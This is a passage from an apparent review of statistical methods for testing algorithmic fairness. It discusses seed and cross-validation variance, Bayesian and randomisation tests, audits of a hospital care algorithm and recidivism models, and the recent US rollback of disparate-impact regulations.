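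Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the variation between runs with little computation by measuring the gap after each epoch of a single run. They compared 200 runs with about 200 epochs of one run, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. The distance was 0.07 and the p-value 0.712. They interpret the p-value as the probability that both sets of scores came from the same distribution, which is a common mistake. With samples of this size, the test detects a difference only if the observed distance exceeds about 0.14, so the distributions could still differ moderately. The method gives a useful rough estimate of the spread, but epochs of one run are not independent, so a test should not count them as separate runs.

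### Recent experiments, including language models

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model, varying the seed and how strongly the system compressed the audio. Across six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, ranged over 4.68 percentage points. The usual 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

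They describe the variation from training as 2.7 times wider, but this compares the range of six values with a 95% interval. The range of six draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations, while a 95% interval covers 3.9, so the ratio of the standard deviations is about four.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the six runs' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on recordings similar to the training data. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

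They also crossed three seeds with three compression settings, training one model for each combination. Seeds accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. To test the seed's share, they shuffled the seed labels separately within each compression setting and reported a p-value of 0.009. However, nine runs cannot give a p-value below 0.028, because six of the 6³ = 216 possible arrangements only rename the seeds, which leaves the seed's share unchanged and makes the minimum 6/216. Either the shuffle included additional runs, or the program compared rounded decimals and missed some exact ties.

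Compression sometimes produced more variation than seeds did, and it explained about 90% of the variation in the gaps for gender and age. With roughly twice as much training data, seeds produced more variation than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

Ginjala and colleagues calculate from the six seeds that two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on the paper's main fairness measure for the difference to exceed seed variation. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the correct threshold could be between about 0.2 and 0.7.

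Other recent experiments show how much depends on the algorithm and the data:

- In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), 20 seeds of a logistic regression used to reduce bias gave almost identical results. For age, it altered 86 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other.
- In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), seed variation was small compared with the differences between methods on every data set except one, which had only 400 test cases.
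- In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), one method's accuracy on photographs of faces had a standard deviation of 0.59 points, but its equalised-odds score had one of 5.76.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases in language models, which are errors of judgement rather than gaps between groups. With some seeds a bias almost disappeared, while with others it was much stronger. Averaging over three seeds recovered the main patterns.

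### Ten thousand cross-validations of one data set

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, measured how often splitting the data differently changes the conclusion of a comparison between two algorithms. They used the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 people, 19% of them aged 25 or under. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 10,000 times, dividing the data into different folds each time, and compared the algorithms on accuracy and on the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people.

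All the algorithms in the two main comparisons were support vector machines, classifiers trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In the first comparison, algorithm A was trained on data altered to hide information about age, and algorithm B was trained with a fairness constraint. In the second, A used the method of Hardt and colleagues to adjust its predictions after training, and B was again the constrained algorithm.

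Barrainkua and colleagues ignored differences of up to one percentage point. Beyond that margin, they counted an algorithm as better overall if it was better on accuracy or fairness and not worse on the other. In the first pair of algorithms, A was more accurate and B fairer in 80% of the cross-validations. In the second pair, B was better overall in 83%. A researcher who ran only one cross-validation would have reached a different conclusion about one time in five for the first pair and one in six for the second.

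They also looked for the most misleading cross-validation in each comparison. In both, A came out better overall, which happened only 4% of the time for the first pair and 2% for the second. These were the worst of 10,000 divisions, so they illustrate a possible error rather than a typical one.

All 10,000 cross-validations used the same 1,000 people. The frequencies, which Barrainkua and colleagues call the ground truth, therefore show how much the verdict depends on the split, but not how it would change with 1,000 new applicants.

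### A Bayesian alternative

Their alternative estimates the probability of each outcome from a single cross-validation. For each group, it starts from the confusion matrix, which counts true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. It then assigns probabilities to the possible true proportions of these four results, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1. Updating a flat prior with the data gives

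Dirichlet(1 + TP, 1 + TN, 1 + FP, 1 + FN).

The added 1s matter more in small groups. In the earlier 100-case example, model A's true positive rate was 0.80 in both groups (32 of 40 cases in one and 8 of 10 in the other). The Bayesian averages are 33/42, or 0.79, and 9/12, or 0.75, so the prior alone creates a gap of nearly 4 points. On German Credit, two other common priors changed the probabilities of the outcomes by at most 0.03.

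Because folds share training data, the method also divides the counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten folds and the common guess of ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 people count as 526. Barrainkua and colleagues adjust the divisor for each algorithm by running extra cross-validations on halves of the data. If the variance of an algorithm's results is twice that of an ordinary support vector machine, the divisor doubles to 3.8. Their paper prints this ratio of variances upside down. The formula works only with the new algorithm's variance in the numerator.

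The computer then draws proportions from each distribution, simulates a new confusion matrix from them, and calculates accuracy and the fairness gap for both algorithms. After many repetitions, the share of draws with each outcome estimates that outcome's probability. The one-point margins define a "region of practical equivalence", and the algorithms count as equivalent if both differences fall inside it.

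| | A better overall | B better overall | Equivalent | A more accurate, B fairer | B more accurate, A fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, 10,000 cross-validations | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian estimate, typical split | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian estimate, misleading split | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Second pair, 10,000 cross-validations | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
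| Bayesian estimate, typical split | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Bayesian estimate, misleading split | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Even on the misleading splits, the method gave the highest probability to the most frequent outcome. This depended on adjusting ρ for each algorithm. With the common guess of 0.1 for both, the misleading split in the second pair gave A a 0.36 probability of being better overall and B only 0.32.

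Unlike a p-value, the Bayesian method can give the probability that one algorithm is better or that two are equivalent. It also assesses accuracy and fairness together. In one test on census data, a model with a fairness constraint had a fairness gap of 1 point instead of 5, but was 0.4 points less accurate. An ordinary comparison shows a trade-off, while the Bayesian method ignores the small loss of accuracy and gives the constrained model a 77% probability of being better overall.

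The answer depends on the margins, however. In the first pair, A was more accurate and B fairer in 96% of cross-validations with no margins, 80% with one-point margins and 56% with two-point margins. An analyst should therefore choose the margins before seeing the results.

The close match in the table is also only partly reassuring. For all ten algorithms that did not use the method of Hardt and colleagues, regions meant to contain 95% of the probability contained over 99% of the 10,000 results. The regions are wider because they also allow for chance in who ends up in the test set, which repeated splits of the same people cannot measure. Simulating a new confusion matrix widens them further by adding the noise of another test set. Separate confusion matrices also do not record which cases both algorithms got right, so the method loses the advantage of testing them on the same people.

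### What a randomisation test would add

A supporter of randomisation tests could point to another of Barrainkua and colleagues' examples, which uses a split from a 2018 paper. Algorithm A had an accuracy of 71% and a gap of 11 points, while B had 61% and 15 points. This suggests that A is both more accurate and fairer, and the Bayesian method gave that outcome a probability of 0.78. But it occurred in only 46% of the 10,000 cross-validations. In another 32%, A was more accurate but B was fairer.

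With the paired randomisation test, the tester would probably have been more cautious about fairness. Suppose the algorithms disagree on 20% of cases, and 70% of people in each age group have good credit, as in the data as a whole. The younger group then has 133 positive cases and the older group has 567. The 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so it is far from significant. The 10-point difference in accuracy is about seven standard errors from zero. The tester would conclude that A's models were more accurate but draw no conclusion about fairness, which fits the 10,000 cross-validations better. The test is only approximate, because each person also helped to train the models for the other folds, and it applies only to the models from that split.

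A randomisation test needs no prior and, when its assumptions hold, limits the false alarm rate, which a posterior probability of 0.83 does not. The tester can also test for practical equivalence by trying to reject every difference larger than the margin, but, as with any margin, this requires the bootstrap or a standard error instead of swaps. Showing that two gaps differ by less than one point also requires a standard error below about 0.6 points, which in this example would take roughly 50 times as many people. Neither approach can determine from 1,000 people which algorithm is better across new training sets without further assumptions, because of the limit on black-box tests described earlier.

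### How papers on bias mitigation test their results

Papers that propose ways to reduce bias usually repeat their experiments, but the repetitions are rarely independent. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds, each of which sets both the initial weights and the split, so the variation from the two cannot be separated. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) averages results over 20 random splits, each with 70% of the data for training. Averaging makes the result more stable, but by the usual correction for overlapping splits, testing the differences from 20 such splits as if they were independent would give a false alarm rate of about 50%.

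More repetitions also cannot correct an unrepresentative test set. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared balanced test sets with random samples of 512 people from census data. The selection-rate gap, averaged over eight mitigation methods, was 138% larger on the random samples.

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, tested their results more formally than is done in many such papers. Their method trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the fairness constraints that the previous ones violated most. They compared three versions of it with ordinary logistic regression on seven data sets with more than two classes. They ran ten-fold cross-validation once on each data set, with the same folds for every method, and applied one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm's correction.

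The Wilcoxon test is a sign-flipping test that replaces the ten differences with their ranks. It assumes that the differences are independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, although Boubekraoui and colleagues describe it as making no assumptions about the samples. The differences are not independent, because the folds' training sets overlap. If the usual guess about their correlation is right, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 12%.

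Holm's method does not fix this, because it requires valid p-values. The problem is worse at the stricter thresholds it uses. Three versions and seven measures make 21 tests per data set, so the first threshold is 0.24%. The true false alarm rate at that threshold would be about 1.5%, six times the intended rate. Across 21 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 28% instead of 5%.

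Some of the results remain significant under a t-test corrected for overlapping folds. On law school admissions data, one version reduced the selection-rate gap between men and women from 0.083 to 0.018. The corrected test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0015 for this change, even under the least favourable assumption about how the two sets of scores vary together. The evidence is weaker for smaller changes, such as the fall from 0.217 to 0.191 in one gap on drug-use data, which the paper also marks as significant.

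The tests could also detect only improvements, not losses of accuracy. On data about crime in US communities, one version's F-score fell from 0.427 to 0.281. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method can improve fairness without compromising effectiveness.

A better test would count each data set once, since the seven data sets share no cases. All three versions reduced the average equal-opportunity gap on all seven. A one-sided sign-flipping test on the seven differences gives a p-value of 1/128, or 0.008. Multiplying by three to allow for the choice of fairness measure gives 0.023. For the version designed for equalised odds, the F-score rose on five data sets and fell by about 3 points on each of the other two.

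## Re-analyses of real decision systems

Researchers can retrain an algorithm thousands of times on benchmark data, but an auditor usually has to judge one system that is already making decisions. Auerbach and colleagues examined one such system, an algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care.

### A hospital's care programme

The algorithm gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrols those above the 97th percentile in an intensive care-management programme. Its developers designed it to predict health-care costs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a model trained to predict health needs instead would select a more equal proportion of Black and White patients.

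Auerbach and colleagues used records of 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as White and 5,582 as Black. They defined accuracy in each group as the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had the following year. A higher number means the programme is reaching sicker people. The fairness gap is the difference between the two averages.

They applied their joint test with seven random splits of the data. On one half of each split, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the number of illnesses from 149 recorded features, not including race. They then compared it with the hospital's algorithm on the other half, with each enrolling about 3% of patients. The first split gave these results:

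| | Hospital's algorithm | Random forest | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average illnesses, enrolled Black patients | 6.33 | 7.44 | 0.0000 |
| Average illnesses, enrolled White patients | 5.14 | 7.35 | 0.0000 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.09 | 0.0000 |

A p-value of 0.0000 means that none of the 10,000 bootstrap samples was as extreme as the real result. Across the seven splits, the joint p-value had a median of 0.0001 and was never above 0.0009, below the threshold of 0.025. Two simpler methods, linear regression and the Lasso, gave medians of 0.0003 and 0.0005. The hospital could therefore have chosen sicker patients from both groups and had a smaller gap.

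To find out how much improvement the data support, Auerbach and colleagues repeated the test with larger and larger margins. They could reject the null hypothesis for reductions in the gap of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy in either group, and for accuracy gains of up to 9% in both groups with no increase in the gap. These are separate limits, so the data do not show that one model could achieve both. The limits are well below the observed changes because they allow for chance. In the first split, the gap fell by 92% and accuracy rose by 18% for Black patients and 43% for White patients. The 9% limit probably comes from the results for Black patients, who gained less and make up only 11% of the data.

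When Auerbach and colleagues redefined accuracy as the average health-care cost of enrolled patients, while still measuring fairness by illnesses, they could no longer reject the null hypothesis that the hospital's algorithm cannot be improved. In both the main text and the appendix, they mistakenly give the null hypothesis as being that the algorithm can be improved, but they state it correctly in a figure caption in the appendix.

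This failure to reject does not show that predicting costs accurately requires the gap. The random forest was predicting illnesses, while the hospital's algorithm was built to predict costs, and Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate trained on costs might have done better. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which analysed data from the same audit, also suggests that enrolled patients may cost more because they receive more care. If so, the hospital's algorithm looks more accurate on a cost-based measure partly because of spending that its own decisions caused. A significance test cannot settle whether the programme should aim to reach costly patients or sick ones.

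The same paper notes that the data Obermeyer and colleagues released to the public are synthetic, meaning computer-generated to resemble the real records. An analysis of the public file can support conclusions about real patients only to the extent that the synthetic records preserve the relationships between illness, cost and race, and a small p-value is not evidence that they do.

### Defendants and census income

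DiCiccio and colleagues tried their group permutation test on two well-known data sets. The first has 6,167 records and comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. The second, Adult, has 48,842 census records and is used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year.

They trained their own logistic regression on each data set, leaving out race and gender, and compared its true and false positive rates for men and women. They did not test the scores that COMPAS gave to defendants, so their results do not directly show whether COMPAS was fair. The results also do not cover the racial differences that made COMPAS controversial.

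A logistic regression gives each person a probability, and the user chooses a threshold above which the prediction is positive. DiCiccio and colleagues varied this threshold from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 shuffles at each value, using about 1,000 test cases from the COMPAS data and 7,400 from Adult. At both extremes, everyone gets the same prediction and the gaps are zero. In between, the gaps rose and fell, and a gap counted as significant only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the gaps from the shuffled data.

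Testing whether a gap is significant is more informative than treating every non-zero gap as unfair, but searching many thresholds for a significant gap raises the false alarm rate. If the system uses one threshold, the auditor should test that one. To make a claim about the whole range, the auditor can use the largest-statistic test across thresholds, just as across metrics.

DiCiccio and colleagues then varied the sample size from about 950 to 4,500 and recorded the smallest gap that was significant at any threshold. This gap shrank as the sample grew. In theory it should fall to about 46% of its original value over this range, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. The smallest significant gap is an optimistic guide to what a test can detect, because it is likely to come from a threshold where nearly everyone gets the same prediction, and rates close to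 0 or 1 vary least. The COMPAS test set was too small for this experiment, so they drew the COMPAS samples from the training data, where a model's errors may not be typical.

They also suggest choosing a sample size by setting the gap of interest equal to two standard errors. A test with that sample size would detect the gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many people.

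### Forecasts of reoffending

A much larger claim of significance comes from Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*. Joshi trained four algorithms on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend. A positive prediction means that the person will not. To test equalised odds, Joshi used cross-validation with 250 folds and calculated each group's true and false positive rates in every fold. Two-sample t-tests then compared the 250 rates for White people with the 250 for Black people. The gaps below are the White rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points:

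| Algorithm | True positive rate gap | t statistic | False positive rate gap | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 33 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 7.1 | 77 | 1.8 | 30 |
| Random forest | 8.8 | 93 | 2.9 | 53 |
| Gradient boosting | 5.4 | 64 | 2.2 | 39 |

Joshi concludes that all four algorithms violate equalised odds. The tests treat each fold's rate, rather than each person, as an independent observation. But any two of the 250 training sets share over 99% of their cases, so we can learn almost nothing from the folds about how the gaps would vary with new training data.

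The t statistics are also too large for this overlap to explain. The paper says that the data cover 250,000 people, but its tables of predictions add up to 25,750 (10,949 White and 14,801 Black). A fold therefore has about 44 White and 59 Black people, and a rate based on so few people should vary by 6 or 7 percentage points from fold to fold.

The problem is clearest for the overall rate of positive predictions, which Joshi tests in the same way. Linear discriminant analysis gave a positive prediction to 38.9% of White people and 34.0% of Black people. With the expected variation between folds, the t statistic would be about 8. Joshi reports 87, which would require the rates to vary by only about 0.6 percentage points between folds. Even with 1,000 people in each fold, the rates would vary by about 2 points, so the reported rates probably do not come from separate test folds.

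It would have been sounder to pool the predictions from all the folds and run a permutation test that shuffles race among the 25,750 people. For linear discriminant analysis, the observed gap in positive predictions would still be about eight standard deviations from zero, which is very strong evidence of a difference. For logistic regression, the positive prediction rates calculated from the paper's counts are 27.8% and 26.9%. This gap of 0.9 points has a p-value of about 0.11, whereas Joshi reports a gap of 2.3 points and a t statistic of 32.

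For equalised odds, the analyst would shuffle race separately among people who reoffended and people who did not. Suppose 10,000 of the 25,750 did not reoffend, in the same racial proportions as the whole data set. The gap in true positive rates would then have a standard error of at most 1 point, so the reported gaps of 4.2 to 8.8 points would remain significant. However, Joshi treats logistic regression's gap of −0.1 points in false positive rates as significant bias against White people. That gap would have a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so it would not be significant.

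Joshi also changed each person's recorded race and reran the models to see whether they use race directly. With linear discriminant analysis, recording White people as Black changed 265 predictions, all from "will reoffend" to "will not". Recording Black people as White changed 354 predictions, all in the opposite direction. The model's predictions were therefore more favourable for Black people than for White people with the same other features, but Black people still received fewer favourable predictions overall because the groups differ in their other recorded features.

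Other definitions of fairness also gave conflicting results. Among people the models predicted would not reoffend, White people were less likely to reoffend, which Joshi interprets as unfair to White people.

### Randomly assigning people to algorithms

All of these analyses used existing data. A company that runs an online service can also conduct an experiment, assigning each user at random to algorithm A or algorithm B and recording what happens. Of the ways to compare algorithms, this is the most similar to Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, because the experimenter controls the random assignment.

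Under the sharp null hypothesis, the assignment affects nobody's outcome. Redrawing the assignment the way it was originally drawn therefore gives an exact test with any statistic, even if users are not independent or representative of a wider population.

Suppose a job site assigns 10,000 members to algorithm A and 10,000 to algorithm B, and 1,000 members in each set belong to a smaller group. In the larger group, 10% of members get a reply from an employer under either algorithm. In the smaller group, 8% get one under A and 9.5% under B, so B appears to reduce the gap from 2 points to 0.5. This change has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a p-value of about 0.26. Detecting it with 80% power would take around 125,000 members in total.

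The experiment needs so many people partly because each person experiences only one algorithm, so the two cannot be compared on the same cases. But it does measure the consequences of using an algorithm, including people's reactions to it. An experiment at the hospital could show whether a different way of choosing patients improved their health, which records of past patients cannot show directly.

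The test is exact only under the sharp null hypothesis. To test whether the gap is unchanged when B may help both groups, the analyst should studentise the change in the gap and rely on a large sample.

The analyst must also redraw the assignments the way the site originally made them. If the site assigned members rather than visits, the analyst has to keep all of a member's visits together. If it assigned members separately within each region, the analyst has to redraw separately within each region too.

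Interaction between members makes the results harder to interpret. If members compete for the same jobs, a woman who gets a reply because of B may displace another woman assigned to A. The test is still exact for the null hypothesis that the assignment affects nobody, but the measured difference may not match the effect of giving B to everyone.

An experiment can also measure inequality without dividing people into groups. DiCiccio and colleagues mention the generalised entropy index, which comes from economics, as one existing measure of unfairness. The job site could use it to compare how unevenly replies are spread among members under each algorithm, and test the difference with the same random redraws. The index would show whether a few members receive most of the replies, but not whether those members mostly belong to one group.

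### Statistical and practical significance in US law

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a policy harms one protected group more than another even if nobody intended it. Auerbach and colleagues describe a three-part process for judging disparate impact:

1. The challenger shows that the policy disproportionately harms a protected group.
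2. The organisation can respond that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. Even then, the policy is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

A group permutation test can provide evidence for the first part. The joint test of accuracy and fairness is meant for the third.

Statistical significance alone is a poor guide to whether a disparity is serious. With as many patients as in the hospital data, enrolment rates of 3.0% and 3.5% would differ significantly at the 5% level. If an employer hires 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 21 of 50 from another, the gap of 18 percentage points is not significant at that level (p = 0.07 in a standard large-sample test).

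Courts disagree about whether a disparity must also be practically significant, or large enough to matter. A 2017 survey of employment cases, cited by Auerbach and colleagues, found that six federal appeals courts endorsed such an inquiry, three opposed it and three had no clear precedent. The joint test can be used under either approach, with margins of zero if practical significance is not considered and larger margins if it is.

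The process comes from employment law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals. It does not mention disparate impact, but federal agencies had prohibited it through regulations. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies.

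The agencies have since been repealing them. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December, arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the old rules pressured organisations to make decisions based on race. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court had assumed, without deciding, that such regulations were valid.

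The Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April 2026 and the Department of Transportation (2026) in June. In July, the Education Department also rescinded its rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced the same change that month. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that it took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

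In January 2025, Auerbach and colleagues argued that a federal agency, likely HHS in a case like the hospital's, could use their result to reject a claim that the algorithm's disparity was necessary. HHS no longer treats an unintentional disparity as a violation of Title VI, so the result would not support such a case today, however small its p-value. The repeal of these regulations does not change Title VII, so the three-part process still applies to employers.

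Organisations that receive federal money may still have reason to measure disparities. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that the Justice Department's repeal is in tension with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that these organisations evaluate the racial impact of seemingly neutral criteria.
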